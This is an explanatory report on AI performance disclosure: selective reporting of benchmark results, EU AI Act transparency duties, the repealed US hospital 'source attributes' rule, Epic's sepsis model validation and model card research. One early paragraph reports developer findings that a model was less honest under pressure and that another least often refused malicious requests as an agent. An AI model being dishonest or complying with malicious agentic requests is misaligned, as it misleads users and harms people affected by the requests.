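Missing information about a model is stronger evidence of poor performance in some markets than in others. In Kadasi and colleagues' data, models with more missing information performed slightly worse, with correlations mostly around −0.15 to −0.18. Many developers of small free models leave information out because nobody wrote the documentation. A large company that publishes 200 pages of results but omits one common test has less of an excuse, so a buyer has more reason to suspect a bad result.

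Leading developers publish unfavourable results. Anthropic reports in its summary for Mythos 5.1 that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and in its card for Opus 5.5 that, of the models tested, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often when working as an agent. Readers still can't tell whether anything is missing from the cards, because they have no list of the tests that a developer ran.

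Choosing which results to publish can mislead buyers even when every published number is correct. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests and each comes out ahead on ten by luck. If each developer publishes only its ten wins, a buyer sees two tables, each showing its publisher's model ahead on every test. Reporting only the best of several settings has a similar but smaller effect. If a developer runs a test at five levels of effort that make no real difference, with a standard error of one point, the best of the five results will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Developers can avoid both problems by deciding which tests and settings to report before seeing the results, or by having somebody else decide.

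### European disclosure duties

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to give deployers instructions for use. These must include the level of accuracy the provider has tested and deployers can expect, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for the specific groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system. Article 15 repeats the requirement to state accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions.

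This resembles the 2019 proposal, but it is legally binding. An employer that buys screening software would be entitled to an accuracy figure, the conditions that could change it and, probably, results by group. The duty applies to the company that builds the software, which may have used another company's language model.

The language model's developer has a weaker duty. Article 53 requires developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task, to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and to meet those companies' own legal duties. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the types and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, its licence, and where its training data came from, but not an error rate.

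The general duty arguably already requires some figures on error, because nobody can understand a model's limitations without them. A developer could reply that the lawmakers wrote a detailed list and left them out. Annex XI also requires developers of the most powerful models to record their evaluation results, but that documentation is for regulators. Developers of freely licensed open models do not have to inform companies that build on them, unless the models are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

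This division is defensible because the error rate that matters to an employer is that of the finished screening software, which has its own instructions and its own kind of applicants, and the model's developer can't measure that. But the software company would choose a model better, and know where to test hardest, if it had the developer's results by task and language. Article 25 gives the company some leverage by requiring the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information that the suppliers will provide. A small software company may still get little from negotiating with a large developer.

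Many deployers fall outside these rules. The Act treats AI that helps courts research facts and law as high-risk, but not AI that reviews documents for a private firm. The law firm with 10,000 documents therefore has no right to an accuracy figure under Article 13.

The duties also start at different times. Those for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys. Employers who buy screening software will therefore go another year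 without a legal right to its accuracy figures. High-risk systems sold before the start date generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

### What the law leaves open

The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to supply the details weren't ready. The Act itself doesn't specify a metric, a minimum number of test cases or a confidence interval, or require a comparison with the people or software the system replaces. Article 13 requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear", but gives no guidance on how to make it both concise and complete. A US rule on health software, since repealed, was more specific about what developers had to supply.

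A provider could probably write "accuracy: 90%" for the detector of privileged documents and claim to have met the duty. A strict regulator could answer that Article 15 requires the *relevant* metrics, and that accuracy alone isn't enough when it hides the fact that 84% of the detector's flags are false. Until standards or court decisions settle the point, providers have room to publish only their most flattering rate, although the legal risk gives cautious ones a reason to publish more than one.

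The Act is even vaguer about confidence in individual outputs. Where applicable, the instructions must include information that helps deployers interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. If screening software shows a score of 80 beside an applicant's name, this rule should at least require the provider to explain what the 80 means. The article does not clearly require the provider to show a score, or to report how often applicants with that score turned out to be suitable.

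## How deploying organisations use the figures they are given

The closest evidence on how organisations use a developer's figures comes from American hospitals. In 2025, under a federal rule, the companies that supply record software to hospitals began showing them how certain predictive tools were built and how well they performed. The government repealed the rule less than two years later, and much of the argument over the repeal was about whether anyone had read the information.

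### The 31 attributes

Nearly all US hospitals keep patient records in federally certified software. ONC, the health department's office for health information technology, sets the certification requirements. In January 2024 it issued a rule, HTI-1, that covered predictive tools developers supply with this software. A typical example is a sepsis alert, which warns staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to an infection.

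From January 2025, the software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes them as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. For some attributes, including performance on data from elsewhere, the software could state that the information was not available. Developers also had to assess and manage the tools' risks.

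ONC expected hospitals to choose more accurate tools as a result. It had forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the attributes and the risk management duty, and in October 2026 it did so in the HTI-5 rule. Both requirements end on December 28, 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the rule cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven others. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, ONC estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. The attributes account for only part of that estimate.

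### What ONC knew about use

In its proposed rule, ONC said developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to engage with the attributes while caring for patients. ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It also knew of no hospital that had dropped a poor algorithm, or tested one on local data, because of the attributes.

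The developers' report came from an April 2025 letter by their trade body, the EHR Association, whose members had to pay for compliance. By then, the attributes had been available to hospitals for less than four months. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) welcomed the adoption of several of its recommendations.

The lack of public evidence means less because no one had been collecting it. ONC had much better data for another part of the same proposal. To show that clinicians routinely used a function for reconciling medication lists, it cited developers' own test reports, in which customers of Epic, the largest maker of hospital record software in the US, had reconciled 66 million medications. It gave no such count for use of the source attributes, although software can usually record who opens a page.

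There could hardly have been any published research yet either. AMIA (2026), an association of more than 6,000 health informatics professionals, pointed out that hospitals had less than a year's experience with the attributes and asked ONC how it had searched for evidence.

Another of ONC's reasons was that the rule applied to certified record software but not to the many other companies that sell AI to hospitals. This is a reasonable complaint, because a hospital comparing a certified tool with an outside product might get the attributes for only one of them. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also argues that developers will have more time for their customers' specific needs. By then, according to Nonalgorithmic, ONC was making the more modest claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care.

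### Readers away from the bedside

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority opposed removing the attributes, and that some commenters thought ONC had looked for the wrong readers. AMIA said the information mainly helps health systems evaluate tools through their AI governance processes and decide what guidance to give staff. Hospitals told the American Hospital Association (2026) that they used the information in procurement and implementation. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the head of a private company, names procurement officers, compliance leads and quality committees as the intended readers.

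Counting how often clinicians open a card would almost entirely miss the committee members who approve AI tools. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 doctors and nurses and a ten-person approval committee. If only the committee reads the attributes of a new sepsis alert, about 1% of staff have opened them, even though those ten people made the hospital's standing decision about the alert.

Low use at the bedside shows that a clinician's screen is a poor place for this information. Even readers of climate statements, who were not under the pressure of treating patients, seldom opened a linked table of definitions. A nurse who has just received an alert needs to know how likely the patient is to have sepsis, and has little use for a description of the training data. ONC therefore had a fair case for no longer requiring the attributes to be displayed at the point of care, but it could have kept a duty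 to supply them to the hospital.

The commenters also offered little evidence that committees used the attributes. The American Hospital Association gave no numbers and no example of a hospital that had rejected a tool because of its attributes. WEDI, a health data industry group, had heard that physicians found the requirement valuable. AMIA conceded that there was too little evidence to judge how well it worked.

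Surveys show that people want this kind of information. AMIA cites one by the American Medical Association in which 72% of physicians called performance and validation data useful. In another, by the Coalition for Health AI, about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. But people may value information that they never look at. AMIA's physician members said they might not always open the details of a model's training, but would be more likely to distrust its advice if the details weren't there. If the mere presence of these details raises trust, it would do so for bad tools as well as good ones.

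Better evidence would come from usage logs, committee minutes and records of which tools hospitals switched on before and after January 2025. After the repeal, some developers will probably continue to publish the attributes while others stop, and researchers could compare what their customers do. The comparison would be imperfect, since developers who volunteer the information may also have better tools.

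### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known case in which a local test contradicted a developer's figure predates these rules. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, whose documentation reported an AUROC of 76% to 83%. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, and guessing scores 50%.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUROC of 63%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 cases. Doctors had already spotted many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases were both flagged by the model and not treated with antibiotics in time.

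Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag more patients at the risk of more false alarms, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. The objection is fair regarding the number of false alarms, but it doesn't explain the gap in AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

Much of the gap probably came from timing and definitions. When the Michigan researchers also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUROC rose to about 80%, within Epic's range. By then, doctors may have started treatment, and their antibiotic orders were one of the model's inputs. A model can score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but such a prediction is of little help to the doctor. A hospital would have needed to know when Epic had counted a prediction as successful, which it could not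 work out from the AUROC alone.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before use. The earlier study came from one health system, but a later study of nine hospitals in a single network found that the original model's performance varied from hospital to hospital. It tended to perform worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses, so an average across all nine would have misled some of the hospitals.

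Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patient records at several Texas hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were false and misleading. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the two settled in September 2024. Under the settlement, Pieces must define any such measure it advertises and explain the calculation. By the rule of three, a developer would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support a rate that low.

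### Which hospitals test for themselves

Many US hospitals report that they test the predictive models they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% had models from the company that supplied their record software, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

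In its analysis of the 2024 survey, ONC reported higher figures, with 71% of hospitals using predictive AI and 82% of those evaluating it for accuracy. Both sets of figures are self-reported, and a hospital could have answered "yes" after a study like Michigan's or after a brief check in a spreadsheet.

Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had models of their own. The hospitals least likely to test therefore tend to have less money and expertise, and they depend most on the developer's figures.

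Deployers may have too little data to check a model's performance themselves. Suppose a small hospital admits 2,000 patients a year and 7% of them, or 140, develop sepsis. If the model catches a third of those cases in a year, the 95% interval for the share it catches runs from about 25% to 41%, which is enough to show that it misses most cases. But if one group of patients accounts for a tenth of the cases, the hospital has only 14 for that group, and the interval runs from roughly 15% to 60%. Small hospitals could pool their records, or the developer could publish results for each group from a larger test.

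Hospitals that don't test a tool themselves often rely on the supplier's assessment of it. California's attorney general began asking hospitals about their decision-making software in 2022. The California Department of Justice (2026) reports that many relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and generally knew little about how it worked. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether that made a difference. Most of this probably describes the period before HTI-1, so it is better evidence of the need for disclosure than of the rule's effect.

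A local test can also reveal harm that accuracy figures don't measure. The same letter describes a tool at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. Clinics double-booked low-resourced and marginalised patients more often. The tool could have predicted absences accurately and still made care worse for the patients who did turn up.

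*HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health sector wants federal help evaluating AI tools. The Medical Group Management Association warned that without the attributes, practices would have to assess vendors' tools on their own. The Coalition for Health AI offers model cards as a voluntary alternative, and the California letter reports that 36 health systems have used them.

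### How engineers and buyers choose

Engineers who pick their own models seem to want documentation but not to trust it fully. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people who reuse models from Hugging Face. The main difficulties the interviewees described were missing information, gaps between claimed and actual performance, and risks in the models. Engineers who expect such a gap will test a model before relying on it, so the model card mostly helps them decide which models are worth testing.

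Engineers can download such a model and try it the same day. A public body buying finished software is in a weaker position, and sometimes nobody there has the job of reading the documents. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. Cities can acquire AI without a full competitive tender, for example through small purchases or free trials, which may bypass the usual review. A better model card would not help a city where a department uses a free tool without telling the purchasing office.

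Both studies are small, and people who agree to an interview about model selection probably take more care over it than most. Still, the studies suggest that a developer should find out who approves its product at a typical customer and send that person the figures.

### Trials of redesigned documents

To make model documentation easier to use, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues built a model card that lets readers type in their own examples and explore how the model performs on different groups of cases (*Interactive Model Cards*, 2022). They interviewed 30 people as those people used standard and interactive cards, first experts and then analysts who use machine learning at work but don't specialise in it.

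The interactive card has a clear advantage over a printed table, because a lawyer could enter a sentence from one of her own documents. But a handful of examples gives a poor estimate of an error rate. If a model mislabels 10% of documents, someone who tries five has a 59% chance of seeing no errors. A card like this should help readers discover kinds of failure to test for, but a few good answers could also make them too confident in the model.

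Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built *RiskRAG*, a system that drafts a risk report for a model from 450,000 model cards and 600 records of real incidents. It ranks the risks, relates them to particular uses and suggests what to do about them. In a first study, 50 developers preferred its reports to standard model cards. In a second, 115 developers, designers and media professionals used the reports to choose a model for a given application, and the researchers concluded that the reports encouraged more careful decisions.

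The second study comes closer than most to the standing decision because participants had to select a model. But they were individuals doing an assigned task, and the researchers did not follow the chosen models into use. More careful deliberation could lead to a better choice, or it could only delay the same one. Readers' preferences are even weaker evidence, since a longer risk report might simply make readers more confident, as longer AI explanations did.

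No known study has randomly assigned disclosure formats to organisations and compared what they then deployed, or how many errors reached their customers. A large developer could run one fairly easily by giving half of its new business customers an overall error rate and the other half separate rates by task, with a note on how to test the model locally. After six months it could compare how many in each group had run a test, which tasks they had given the model and how much of its output they checked. To find out whether decisions had improved, it would also need a sample of customers willing to let an expert grade the model's work.

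### Test kits, contract terms and change notices

Until someone runs such a study, developers have to judge what to offer besides a published figure. The figure is free to deployers and helps them narrow down a list of models, but Michigan's results show why a deployer may also want its own test.

A test kit helps the deployer measure the model on the deployer's own cases. It might contain instructions for drawing a random sample, a form for recording the correct answers, and software that calculates error rates and intervals. In 2024 Epic released Seismometer, free software that hospitals can use to evaluate AI models on their own patients. For the law firm, an expert would need a little over eight hours to label 500 documents at a minute each.

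The deployer still has to supply the correct answers, which for sepsis means agreeing on when the condition began. A developer that writes the kit also chooses the measures, so it could carry a flattering definition into every customer's results. An independent body could write the kit instead, or at least check the definitions.

A contract can shift some of the cost of errors to the developer. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. A buyer could also ask for a performance guarantee, although the standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI offer none.

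Such a guarantee has to allow for chance. Suppose a developer promises an error rate of at most 5%, to be tested on 500 of the firm's documents. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the test will show a higher rate almost half the time. The parties could agree to count only a result above 7% as a breach, which would reduce the chance of wrongly finding one to about 2%. But a model with a true error rate of 7% would then pass about half the time. With 2,000 documents, the threshold could be 6% at roughly the same risk to the developer, and a model with a true error rate of 7% would fail more than nine times in ten.

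Few small deployers could negotiate this. AMIA feared that once features were no longer part of certification, developers might sell them as paid extras that smaller organisations couldn't afford. Without a rule that gives every customer the same information, those with the most bargaining power get it through their contracts. Large hospital systems could help smaller deployers by insisting that developers publish what they supply under contract.

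Deployers need change notices because all the other figures go out of date. A hospital that had measured the accuracy of Epic's original sepsis model would have had to measure it again after Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The essay in The Regulatory Review proposes keeping the attributes in a machine-readable form with version numbers, available through a standard software connection. A hospital's governance software could then alert its committee whenever a figure or model version changed, so nobody would have to reread the whole card.

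Developers cannot warn a deployer when the deployer's own cases change. When COVID-19 reached the US in spring 2020, researchers counted the Epic sepsis model's alerts at 24 hospitals. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the University of Michigan temporarily turned the alerts off. The hospitals could see the problem in their own alert counts without waiting to establish which patients had sepsis.

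However, deployers have to interpret such counts carefully. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, is piloting AI that reviews requests to cover treatment. Records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. Nonalgorithmic describes this as reviewers reversing more than half of what the AI did not approve. That would be alarming if the AI had recommended refusing those requests, but much less so if it had only passed the unclear ones to a person. Medicare could estimate the error rate by having clinicians also review a random sample of the requests the AI approved.
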